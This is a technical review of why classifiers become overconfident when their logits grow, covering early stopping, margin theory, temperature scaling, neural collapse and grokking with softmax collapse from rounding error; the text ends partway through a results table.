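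The stopping rule ends gradient descent when the weight norm reaches four times that of the ideal classifier. When the variances of the input's components shrink fast enough, no method can improve on the resulting error rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the variance of the i-th component falls like 1/i², the excess error shrinks like n^(-2/3), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many examples. For interpolating classifiers with about n log n dimensions, the excess error is at least a constant divided by log n, and halving that bound requires squaring the number of examples. The proof also works without the assumption that only a few components matter.

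### When fitting the noise does little harm

Other results show that a classifier can fit noisy labels and still predict new ones almost as well as possible. Researchers call this benign overfitting. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) studies it for the max-margin classifier. As in the model of Buna and colleagues, the inputs form two clusters and some labels are flipped at random.

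When there are far more dimensions than examples, and the noise is spread evenly enough across the dimensions, the noise in one input is almost at right angles to the noise in every other. The classifier can therefore fit a flipped label by adding a component along that example's own noise. This component hardly affects how new inputs are classified, because they have almost no overlap with it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also determine when this works. Suppose the noise has similar variance in all d dimensions and d is much larger than n². The error rate then approaches the share of flipped labels if and only if the distance from the origin to each cluster's centre is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4). With 100 examples and a million dimensions, that threshold is 10, while a typical noise vector is about 1,000 long. The clusters can therefore be close together compared with the noise around them.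 *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the theory to classifiers with a constant term and finds the same threshold when the noise is equal in all directions.

These findings are compatible with the lower bounds on error, which concern problems with only slightly more dimensions than examples. When d is much larger than n, the general bound of Buna and colleagues is proportional to n/d, so it approaches zero as d grows relative to n. Deng and colleagues found cases in which error was lowest at a number of features in the separable range.

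A classifier that overfits benignly still predicts classes well, but its probabilities can be overconfident. If 10% of labels are flipped, its test accuracy can approach 90% while its confidence approaches 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is then about 0.10, and its loss on the flipped test labels keeps growing with the weights.

### Overconfidence without diverging weights

Logistic regression can be overconfident even when its weights don't diverge. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) analyses the case with many more examples (n) than dimensions (d), where the loss has a finite minimum. The inputs are again assumed to be Gaussian and the labels to follow a logistic model. The fitted classifier is still overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n when that ratio is small.

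An error in direction alone can make the classifier overconfident. Suppose the fitted weights have the same length as w\*, which is 1, but point 45 degrees away from it, and the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. When the classifier's score is 2, its predicted probability is 0.88. The true score for these inputs averages 2 × cos 45°, or 1.41, and varies around that value, so the true frequency of the positive class is about 0.78. The weights would have to be shorter than w\* for the predicted probabilities to match the true frequencies.

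Temperature scaling can shorten the weight vector this way after training. It can bring the ECE close to zero in this example, but it can't turn the weights toward w\*, so the error rate stays the same and individual inputs still receive the wrong probabilities. Similarly, rescaling a diverged classifier that has fitted noise removes most of its overconfidence but recovers none of the lost accuracy.

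### Early stopping and L2 regularisation

L2 regularisation is the penalty form of weight decay. Wu and colleagues compare the L2-regularised solution with the weights that unregularised gradient descent reaches after t steps from zero. They set the penalty strength λ to 1/(ηt), where η is the step size, so a longer run corresponds to a weaker penalty.

For any smooth convex loss and a small enough step size, the distance between the gradient descent weights and the regularised weights is at most 0.71 times the length of the gradient descent weights. The angle between the two weight vectors is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the gradient descent weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the regularised ones.

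The one-weight example from the beginning provides a simple check. With λ = 0.01, the regularised weight was 3.36, which gives a probability of 0.966. Gradient descent with small steps reaches a weight of about 4.57 when ηt is 100, which is 1.36 times as large and gives a probability of 0.990.

The general bound allows much larger differences between early stopping and the matching L2 penalty. Multiplying a score by 3.415 turns a probability of 0.75 into 0.98, and an angle of 45 degrees can change many predicted classes. An engineer therefore can't replace early stopping with the penalty and expect the same confidence. The connection is useful mainly for theory, because it lets Wu and colleagues adapt their early-stopping guarantees to L2 regularisation.

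The two paths can come much closer late in training. On separable data, the regularised weights also grow without limit as λ falls, and they turn toward the same max-margin direction. If the support vectors span all the directions in the data, λ can be chosen for each t so that the distance between the two weight vectors shrinks to zero. Without that condition, the distance can grow forever, though very slowly, as Wu and colleagues show with an example of two training points.

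### Calibration guarantees for regularised training

*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) proves a guarantee on smooth calibration error for L2-regularised training, without assuming that the true model is logistic. Smooth calibration error multiplies the difference between each label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability by a factor between -1 and 1 that may change only gradually with the prediction. The error is the largest average that any such factor can produce. Unlike the ECE, it needs no bins.

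The argument is simplest for squared error. If a gentle adjustment of the predictions, such as pulling the highest ones down, would lower the training loss by more than λ, then training would have produced the adjusted predictor instead, provided that the model class includes it and the penalty never exceeds λ. So no such improvement remains at the optimum, and the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most √λ, which is 0.1 when λ = 0.01.

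On new data, the bound has a second term that grows as λ shrinks, because a weaker penalty leaves more room to fit noise. The full bound is loose. For logistic regression on a single input with a Laplace kernel, which scores an input by its similarity to the training examples, the bound is about 0.4 at λ = 0.01 even with a million examples, on a measure that can't exceed 1.

The proof also requires that adjusting a model's scores always gives another model in the same class. Ordinary linear classifiers fail this condition, because a nonlinear adjustment makes their scores nonlinear. The Laplace kernel meets it for one-dimensional inputs but not in higher dimensions, where Fujisawa and Futami prove a weaker bound. The one-dimensional case is still useful, because recalibrating a trained binary classifier means fitting a new function to a single score.

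In their experiments on one-dimensional data, calibration was best at an intermediate λ. For logistic regression, the calibration error fell again at extremely large λ because the model predicted the overall frequency of the positive class for every input, like the classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) similarly finds overconfidence under weak regularisation and underconfidence under strong regularisation. It also finds that choosing λ for the lowest loss gives better calibration than choosing it for the lowest error rate.

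### Choosing when to stop in practice

The stopping rules of Wu and colleagues and of Buna and colleagues both depend on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. The theorems prove that gradient descent has a good stopping time, but they don't provide a way to find it. Buna and colleagues note that the theory of stopping rules based on data is best developed for regression. Classification is harder because training uses the logistic loss, while the goal is to minimise the error rate.

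In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue that the obvious substitute, stopping at the lowest loss on held-out data, is a compromise between two parts of the expected loss. One is calibration error, and the other is refinement error, the loss that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the model's probabilities. They prove for a model of high-dimensional logistic regression that the two are lowest at different strengths of L2 regularisation.

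Their alternative is to apply temperature scaling to the validation predictions after each epoch, keep the version of the model with the lowest loss after scaling, and then calibrate that version. This gave a lower test loss across several kinds of model and data. It also suits the problem described here, because temperature scaling can correct the length of the weight vector after training but not its direction.

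The guarantees also depend on the logistic model being correct. If it is wrong, early stopping still brings the expected loss close to that of the best linear classifier, under mild conditions on the inputs. But that classifier's probabilities may be far from the true ones, so Wu and colleagues' bounds on calibration and error rate no longer follow.

In an earlier paper, *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021), Ji, Li and Telgarsky avoid this limitation for networks with one hidden layer, training only the weights between the input and the hidden layer. As the data, width and training time increase together, early-stopped gradient descent recovers the true probabilities for almost any noisy labelling of bounded inputs. They don't prove that early stopping is necessary for these networks, but they show that with a single input variable, a classifier that fits every noisy label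 and behaves regularly between neighbouring training points can't reach the best possible error rate.

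## Image classifiers trained past zero training error

Image classifiers often reach zero training error well before training ends. If a deep network is trained without weight decay, its weights then keep growing and its training loss keeps falling toward zero, much as they do for the linear classifier on separable data. Mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of network. Their theorems don't determine how confident a network becomes on new images, and experiments suggest that growing weights only partly explain that confidence.

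### Margins in deep networks

Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles its logits, and in a deep network the effect compounds from layer to layer. Lyu and Li (2019) study homogeneous networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, have this property if their layers have no bias terms (added constants), and L is then the number of layers. Doubling the weights of such a network with three layers multiplies its logits by eight and leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

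To compare weight vectors of different lengths, Lyu and Li use the normalised margin. An example's margin is here the correct logit minus the largest other logit, and the normalised margin is the smallest margin in the training set divided by the L-th power of the weight norm. Their theorem covers losses with an exponential tail, including cross-entropy. It applies from the moment the total training loss falls below log 2, or 0.69. (A misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, so the network must by then classify every training example correctly.)

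From that moment, the loss tends to zero and the weight norm grows without bound. A smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and its difference from the exact normalised margin tends to zero. The proof splits each movement of the weights into an increase in norm and a change in direction. Any change in direction raises the smoothed margin, and an increase in norm never lowers it.

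The norm grows like (log t)^(1/L), which is slower than in the linear case. But the logits scale with the L-th power of the norm, so the margins still grow like log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, log t doubles, so the margins of a three-layer network roughly double while its norm grows by only about 26%. A nearly flat weight-norm curve therefore doesn't show that confidence has stopped rising.

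The proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For ordinary gradient descent, it requires the logits to vary smoothly with the weights, which rules out ReLU.

Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a constant step size, the normalised margin rose slowly, to about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). When they increased the step size as the loss shrank, the normalised margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. A loss that small requires a margin above 1,800 on every training image. The longer training made the network more robust, so that larger changes to an image were needed to alter its answer, on both training and test images.

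### A stationary point of the margin problem

Finding the largest normalised margin is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li prove that the direction of the weights approaches a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of this problem, a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution. At such a point, the weight vector is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the smallest margins.

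For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution meets these conditions. For a deep network, other points can too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the largest possible margin, as Vardi also notes. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that even in two-layer ReLU networks, gradient flow can converge to a direction where small changes would increase the margin, with a probability bounded away from zero under reasonable random starting weights. The linear theorem identifies the final boundary from the data alone, but no theorem does this for deep networks in general.

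Most modern image classifiers aren't homogeneous either, because they have bias terms and many have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a toy network with two weights v and w, a residual connection gives the score v(1 + w)x, which equals vx + vwx. Doubling both weights doubles the first term and quadruples the second. When both weights are 10 and x is 1, the terms are 10 and 100, so the second term already dominates.

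Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, prove a theorem for this observation under two conditions. The part of the network that departs from exact scaling must grow more slowly than the output, as vx does, and the training loss must fall below a threshold that becomes stricter as this part grows. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the weight norm then diverges, the direction of the weights converges, and the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the dominant part alone (vwx in the toy network). With further technical conditions, the result extends to gradient descent with large steps.

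These results explain why the logits of an unregularised network keep growing on training images. They don't cover weight decay, which most engineers use, or what happens on images the network gets wrong.

### A network trained for 4,000 epochs

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a constant step size and no regularisation.

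| Epoch | Norm of the last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Over the run, the last layer's norm doubled and the validation loss roughly doubled, while the validation error fell by more than a quarter. Each doubling of training time added between 0.7 and 3.1 to the norm, which is broadly consistent with logarithmic growth.

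Much of this happened before the network had fitted its training set, so the full run isn't a clean test of the theory. The rows from epoch 400 onward are a cleaner test, because by then the network misclassified only about 35 of the 50,000 training images. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the validation error hardly changed, but the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts this pattern when some validation images remain on the wrong side of the boundary.

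### Weight magnification

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. They tracked the loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified test images. After epoch 150, the average test loss rose markedly. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the increase came entirely from misclassified images. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose over the same period.

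The network's probabilities also became more concentrated on a single class, whether its answer was right or wrong. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to what they call weight magnification, in which the optimiser keeps enlarging the weights after the network has fitted its training images. This enlarges the logits on every image, including those the network gets wrong.

To test the explanation, they measured the norm of the last layer in this network and in others trained with focal loss, an alternative that gives less emphasis to examples the network already fits well. The cross-entropy network's norm was smaller at first but overtook the others between epochs 150 and 250, as that network's calibration was getting worse.

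The timing supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Mukhoti and colleagues also cut the step size tenfold at epoch 150, which by itself changes how closely a network fits its data. Logits can also grow without longer last-layer weights if the layer's input features become longer or align better with those weights. A stricter test would change only the weight norm.

### Early checkpoints

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tracked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, and the language model Llama3-8B fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE was lowest at an early checkpoint and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

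Their results on SciQ, another set of science questions, show that calibration can worsen much more than accuracy improves. Between an early and a late stage of fine-tuning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its ECE rose from 2.82% to 6.33%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a second language model, accuracy rose more, from 95.3% to 96.7%, and ECE rose less, from 2.37% to 3.14%.

Stopping training early can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the checkpoint of their cross-entropy network with the lowest validation ECE, calibration on test images improved, but test error was considerably higher. A language model that already answers most questions correctly before fine-tuning has less accuracy to lose by stopping early.

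Xie and colleagues did not report weight norms, so their results don't show that larger weights caused the overconfidence. The best ResNet-50 checkpoint was at epoch 60, which is also when they first cut the step size. They trained that network with a weight decay of 0.0005, which keeps the weights from growing forever, but a finite optimum can still be overconfident. In the one-weight example, a penalty of 0.001 left the confidence on a perfectly fitted example at 0.995. A network can thus become overconfident on its way to a finite optimum if that optimum is fitted to training images it always classifies correctly.

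### Curvature and training margins

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) relate calibration to the curvature of the training loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and measured expected calibration error (ECE) and curvature throughout training. On the training images, both rose early, peaked at about the same time and then fell.

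Their explanation is that training ECE and curvature both depend on the margins. Let Q be the average of exp(-margin) over the training images, where the margin is again the correct logit minus the largest other logit. Once a network with K classes fits every training image, its training ECE lies between Q/K and (K - 1)Q. The curvature is at most a constant times Q if small weight changes can move the logits only by a limited amount.

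Once an image classifier reaches 100% training accuracy, any calibration error on the training images is underconfidence, which larger margins remove. An engineer who measures calibration on training data will therefore see steady improvement as the weights grow, even though the same growth makes the network overconfident on new images.

The loss also becomes flatter as confidence grows. With two classes, its curvature with respect to the logit gap is p(1 - p), where p is the predicted probability. The curvature is 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so a flat training loss can be a sign of extreme confidence.

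On test images, the relationship between curvature and calibration depended on the optimiser.

| Optimiser | Correlation of ECE with curvature, training images | Correlation of ECE with curvature, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | -0.10 |

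SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, and AdamW is Adam with a separate weight decay step. This divergence is consistent with the theory. The upper bound on ECE also holds for test images, but it is too loose to be of much use there. A single misclassified image with a margin of -10 adds about 22,000 to the sum behind Q. In a set of 10,000 test images, that image alone raises the bound to about 20, while ECE can never exceed 1.

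With Muon, the training ECE fell almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues link this to unusually large training margins, which agrees with Mukhoti and colleagues' account. But Muon doesn't always produce worse calibration than other optimisers. In a second experiment, on a deeper network (ResNet-20), its test ECE was 0.065, between AdamW's 0.061 and stochastic gradient descent's 0.081. SAM had the lowest test ECE, at 0.020, and the highest accuracy.

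Curvature is better understood as accompanying overconfidence than as a rival cause, because large training margins under cross-entropy reduce curvature and raise confidence at the same time. The two explanations therefore largely describe one process, but curvature also gives a reason to expect different optimisers to follow different routes. Morosini and colleagues have tested this only on small image classifiers.

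### Tighter clusters of features

Late training also changes the features, the vector of numbers that the last layer receives for each image. Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, describe a pattern that Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020 and named neural collapse. It has four parts:

- The features of all training images in a class converge to a single point.
- The class averages become equally long and spread out as far from one another as possible. With ten classes, measured from their common centre, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
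- The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's average.
- The network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

Pan and Cao found that neural collapse was clearest in networks with strong weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales the features within each batch of images. This is the opposite of the association one would expect if ever-growing weights produced the collapse. They also prove that when the regularised loss is nearly optimal, the features must be close to the collapsed pattern, with a tighter guarantee for stronger weight decay. The error term in the guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of classes divided by the penalty strength λ. For ten classes and a λ of 0.0005, that ratio is 20,000, so the theorem supports the direction of the effect but gives no useful estimate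 of its size in ordinary training.

Neural collapse fixes the angles between the classes, but confidence also depends on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, so tight clusters don't require extreme confidence. For ten fully collapsed classes, the correct logit exceeds each of the others by 10/9 times the product of the two lengths. With the same angles, the confidence is 0.966 if that product is 5 and 0.9999 if it is 10.

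Training an image classifier past zero training error can still remove useful information. Xie and colleagues plotted the features of their ResNet-50 in two dimensions, shading each point by the model's confidence. At epoch 40, the clusters were blurred and accuracy was lowest. At epoch 60, the clusters were distinct, with low-confidence images near their edges. By epoch 200, the clusters were most compact and the low-confidence images had almost vanished. Such plots can distort distances, but another measurement was consistent with them. Xie and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images into certain and uncertain groups by the early model's confidence. As ordinary training continued, confidence in the uncertain group rose until it was close to that in the certain group.

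They also replaced the last layer with a simple rule that compares the direction of an image's features with the average direction of each class. The ECE of this rule was lowest at epoch 60 and rose afterwards. Since the rule ignores the lengths of features and weights, growing norms can't fully explain the increase. (The rule does need one scaling factor to turn similarities into probabilities, and fitting that factor on training images can produce overconfidence of its own.)

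### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Engineers can simply let the network become overconfident and divide its logits by a temperature afterwards. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on eleven combinations of model and dataset, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation data. For networks trained with cross-entropy, ECE fell in every case. Five of the results are below.

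| Model | Data | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.35% | 2.5 | 1.35% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 17.52% | 2.1 | 3.42% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-100 | 20.98% | 2.3 | 4.27% |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% | 1.4 | 5.48% |
| Convolutional network | 20 Newsgroups (text) | 17.92% | 3.4 | 2.39% |

Dividing the logits by a single temperature removes most, but not all, of the miscalibration, which supports the view that much of it comes from the logits' scale. The temperature applies to right and wrong answers alike, so it also lowers confidence in correct predictions.

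Temperature scaling, like any rescaling of the logits, doesn't change the predicted class of each image. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of images by confidence, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes, the ranking can change, because the top probability depends on the gaps between the top logit and all the others, and the temperature alters the effects of large and small gaps by different amounts.

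In an example with two images and ten classes, image A has one rival class 1 below the top logit and the other eight 12 below. For image B, all nine rivals are 3.5 below.

| Image | Top probability at temperature 1 | Top probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: one close rival | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| B: nine distant rivals | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The network is more confident about B at temperature 1 and about A at temperature 2, and neither ranking is right in general. The order changes because B's nine distant rivals together gain a lot of probability at the higher temperature.

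Mukhoti and colleagues' results include cases where applying a temperature reordered images. They ranked images by entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probabilities, to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random house number has a higher entropy than a random CIFAR-10 photograph. A temperature can change the AUC only by changing the order of the images. It lowered the AUC slightly for a ResNet-110, from 61.7% to 59.7%, and raised it slightly for a wider network, from 96.8% to 97.6%.

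### Data that differ from the validation set

A temperature fitted on one kind of data may be wrong for another. The earlier two-class model gives every input the same logit gap and is right 90% of the time, so the best temperature sets its confidence to 0.90. If the model is then run on harder inputs, where it is right 70% of the time, and its logits don't shrink, its confidence stays at 0.90 and its ECE is 0.20. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that temperature scaling fails when the data change, as Mukhoti and colleagues recount.

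Logits often shrink somewhat on unfamiliar data, but not necessarily by enough to match the drop in accuracy. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and also tested it on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations. Without temperature scaling, accuracy was 92.8% on ARC-Easy and 72.1% on CommonsenseQA, and ECE was 6.5% and 25.4%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell only from 99.4% to 97.5% while its accuracy fell by about 21 points. A temperature chosen to remove the 6.5-point excess on ARC-Easy would probably leave much of the 25-point excess on CommonsenseQA. The same model had an ECE of 6.7% on SciQ, so no single correction suits all three datasets.

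### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Many systems let a model decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a human reviewer. If the model is overconfident, the people who run such a system can underestimate how many mistakes it makes. A ResNet-50 that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 misclassified 23.3% of test images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 17.5%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, a manager who trusted its probabilities would expect about 580 mistakes in 10,000 images instead of the actual 2,330. After temperature scaling, the expected number is within about 340 of the actual one.

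How much the temperature helps depends on how the system picks cases for review. It matters a great deal if the system sends a reviewer every case below a fixed confidence. With two classes and a temperature of 2.5, a threshold of 0.9 on the corrected probabilities corresponds to 0.996 on the original ones. An engineer who keeps the threshold at 0.9 but skips the correction lets through, unreviewed, every case with an original confidence between 0.9 and 0.996.

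If reviewers instead check a fixed number of the least confident cases each day, only the ranking matters. Applying a temperature then doesn't change which cases they check when there are two classes, but with more classes it may improve or worsen the selection. Losing low-confidence features is the more serious concern here, because if late training gives an ambiguous image the same logits as a clear one, no later adjustment of the logits can separate them.

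The size of that loss is uncertain. Xie and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to stay close to the early model's predictions and features. On CIFAR-10, this reduced ECE from 3.36% to 0.54%. But it raised the AUC for distinguishing familiar images from those of other datasets, which tests ranking, by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Ordinary late training may therefore damage the probabilities much more than the ranking, although detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting misclassified ones.

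A reviewer who sees only low-confidence cases cannot discover confident mistakes. Checking a random sample of the cases the model handled alone would reveal them and also show when the data have changed enough to require a new temperature.

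## Small networks whose logits reach the limits of computer arithmetic

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so logits that keep growing eventually corrupt the calculation of the loss. Small networks trained on arithmetic problems can reach this limit within a few thousand steps. These networks quickly fit all their training examples, which never contradict one another. Researchers then keep training for a long time because of an effect called grokking.

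### Grokking

A network groks when it first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, and much later learns the general rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, for networks trained on tables of operations such as modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, trains on part of the table and has to fill in the rest.

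A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached near-perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Its validation accuracy improved little until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect close to step one million. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so an engineer who stopped training when it began to rise would have kept a network that had only memorised.

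That run used Adam without weight decay. Weight decay helped more than any other change Power and colleagues tried. Without it, networks trained with cross-entropy on smaller training sets often never grok. The growth of the logits may explain why.

### Naïve loss minimisation

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on addition modulo 113, typically using 40% of the 12,769 possible sums as training data. Once a network had fitted its training set, the gradient turned toward a direction that multiplies all the logits by the same factor. Prieto and colleagues call movement in this direction naïve loss minimisation, because it lowers the loss without changing any predicted class. In a homogeneous network, this movement scales up the weight vector, as in the linear classifier.

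In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. The part of such an update that changes the direction of the weights is 0.44 times as long as the whole update, so the network can still learn, but slowly.

In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) tested whether grokking is delayed by the weight norm itself or by the logits. Truong trained networks on addition modulo 59 and rescaled their weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Raising that value by 15% increased the median time to grok from 3,675 steps to 12,600. When Truong kept the higher norm but divided the logits by a fixed temperature of 1.7 before computing the loss, grokking took 3,450 steps. Restoring the logits to their original scale removed 83% of the extra delay, and 89% in networks trained on addition modulo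 97.

Under cross-entropy, a larger weight norm delays grokking mainly by enlarging the logits. Under squared error, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, raising the norm still delayed grokking, but by about half as much and not through larger logits.

### Softmax collapse

A computer stores a number as b significant binary digits multiplied by a power of two, where b is fixed. The next number above 1 is then 1 + 2^(1-b), and adding less than half of that gap to 1 leaves it unchanged.

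This matters for the softmax because standard software first subtracts the largest logit from every logit to keep the exponentials from overflowing. If the correct class has the largest logit, it contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum of exponentials, and the other classes together contribute exp(-m), where m is the logit margin. Maaz (2026) shows in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that 1 + exp(-m) rounds to 1 when exp(-m) is below 2^(-b), or equivalently when m exceeds b log 2.

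| Number format | Significant binary digits | Largest margin before rounding | Total probability of wrong classes at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| fp32 | 24 | 16.6 | 6 in 100 million |
| fp64 | 53 | 36.7 | 1 in 9 quadrillion |

Above the threshold, the computed probability of the correct class is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient for the correct logit is that probability minus 1, so it is also 0. The gradients for the wrong logits stay nonzero, because computers represent numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1.

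*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three logits of 9, -9 and -9, where the first class is correct. The margin is 17.3, just above the fp32 threshold. The exact gradients are about -3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct logit and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the others, and they sum to zero. Standard fp32 software returns a gradient of 0 for the correct logit and leaves the other two gradients unchanged, so training still pushes the wrong logits down but no longer pushes the correct one up.

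Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse. In their experiments, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, which was earlier in fp32 than in fp64. With a small enough training set, the collapse began before the network had made any progress on new sums. To check the cause, they removed the gradient for the correct class from a network that was learning the general rule, and it stopped learning in much the same way.

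### Loss spikes

With Adam, rounding can produce repeated spikes in the training loss. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak and Littwin, 2022) describes long runs in which the loss stayed near zero between spikes, while the norm of the last layer grew in cycles. Without regularisation, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of these cycles.

Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by the recent size of that gradient. When most training examples have passed the rounding threshold, the gradients are tiny, and so is the number Adam divides by. If a few examples then fall back below the threshold, their correct-class gradients reappear at full size. Adam is still dividing by a tiny number, so it takes a step large enough to ruin the network's predictions. The loss jumps, the running averages recover, and the cycle begins again.

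In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this step. Before a spike, the average gradient was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A gradient that reappears at the fp32 threshold is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 40 times as large. With a step size of 0.001 and their settings for Adam's averages, the formula gives an update of about 0.0004 per weight. They measured the same update size at the spike, up from about 0.00001 just before it.

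Liu and colleagues also explain why examples fall back below the threshold when there is no weight decay. Exact gradients sum to zero across the classes, which keeps the average of the last layer's weight vectors fixed. Softmax collapse breaks this balance, so the average weight vector drifts away from the average feature vector. The average feature vector then drifts too, and each drift strengthens the other. They prove that both averages grow exponentially if the features have already collapsed into tight clusters and the probability left on wrong classes changes slowly. This growth eventually shrinks the margins of outlying examples.

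The theorems on linear and homogeneous networks assume exact arithmetic and predict that margins grow logarithmically under gradient descent. Some of the norm growth in long unregularised runs may therefore come from rounding rather than from the shape of cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues substantially slowed norm growth late in training in an image classifier trained on small batches by removing the average weight vector from the last layer.

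The evidence that rounding causes the spikes is strong. Liu and colleagues eliminated them by computing the loss in fp64 while keeping the rest of the network in fp32. Forcing the gradients to sum to zero also worked. Conversely, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that lowering the precision of the loss calculation produced spikes in a one-layer network. That paper also found that many one-layer networks trained with weight decay grok without spikes, so spikes aren't necessary for grokking.

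The spikes can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on the network. Liu and colleagues trained on modular division without weight decay and saw test accuracy rise with each spike until it reached 100%. Barron and colleagues saw a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% in a network with neither weight decay nor layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations for each input).

### An exact formula

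Barron and colleagues remove the rounding error by rearranging the calculation. The standard formula for the correct logit's gradient is 1/(1 + exp(-m)) - 1, where m is the margin. They rewrite it as -exp(-m)/(1 + exp(-m)), which is algebraically equal but avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Even if the denominator rounds to 1, the gradient stays accurate until the margin is about 88, when exp(-m) becomes too small to store. They similarly compute the loss with a standard function that evaluates log(1 + x) accurately for tiny x.

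They compared the two versions on a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 31, using AdamW with strong weight decay. They also varied ε, the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator. The table gives average test accuracy with the final logit margin in brackets.

| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3% (5.1) | 94.9% (5.6) | 94.2% (5.8) |
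| Standard, fp32 | 94.3% (13.0) | 96.4% (15.1) | 96.5% (12.7) |
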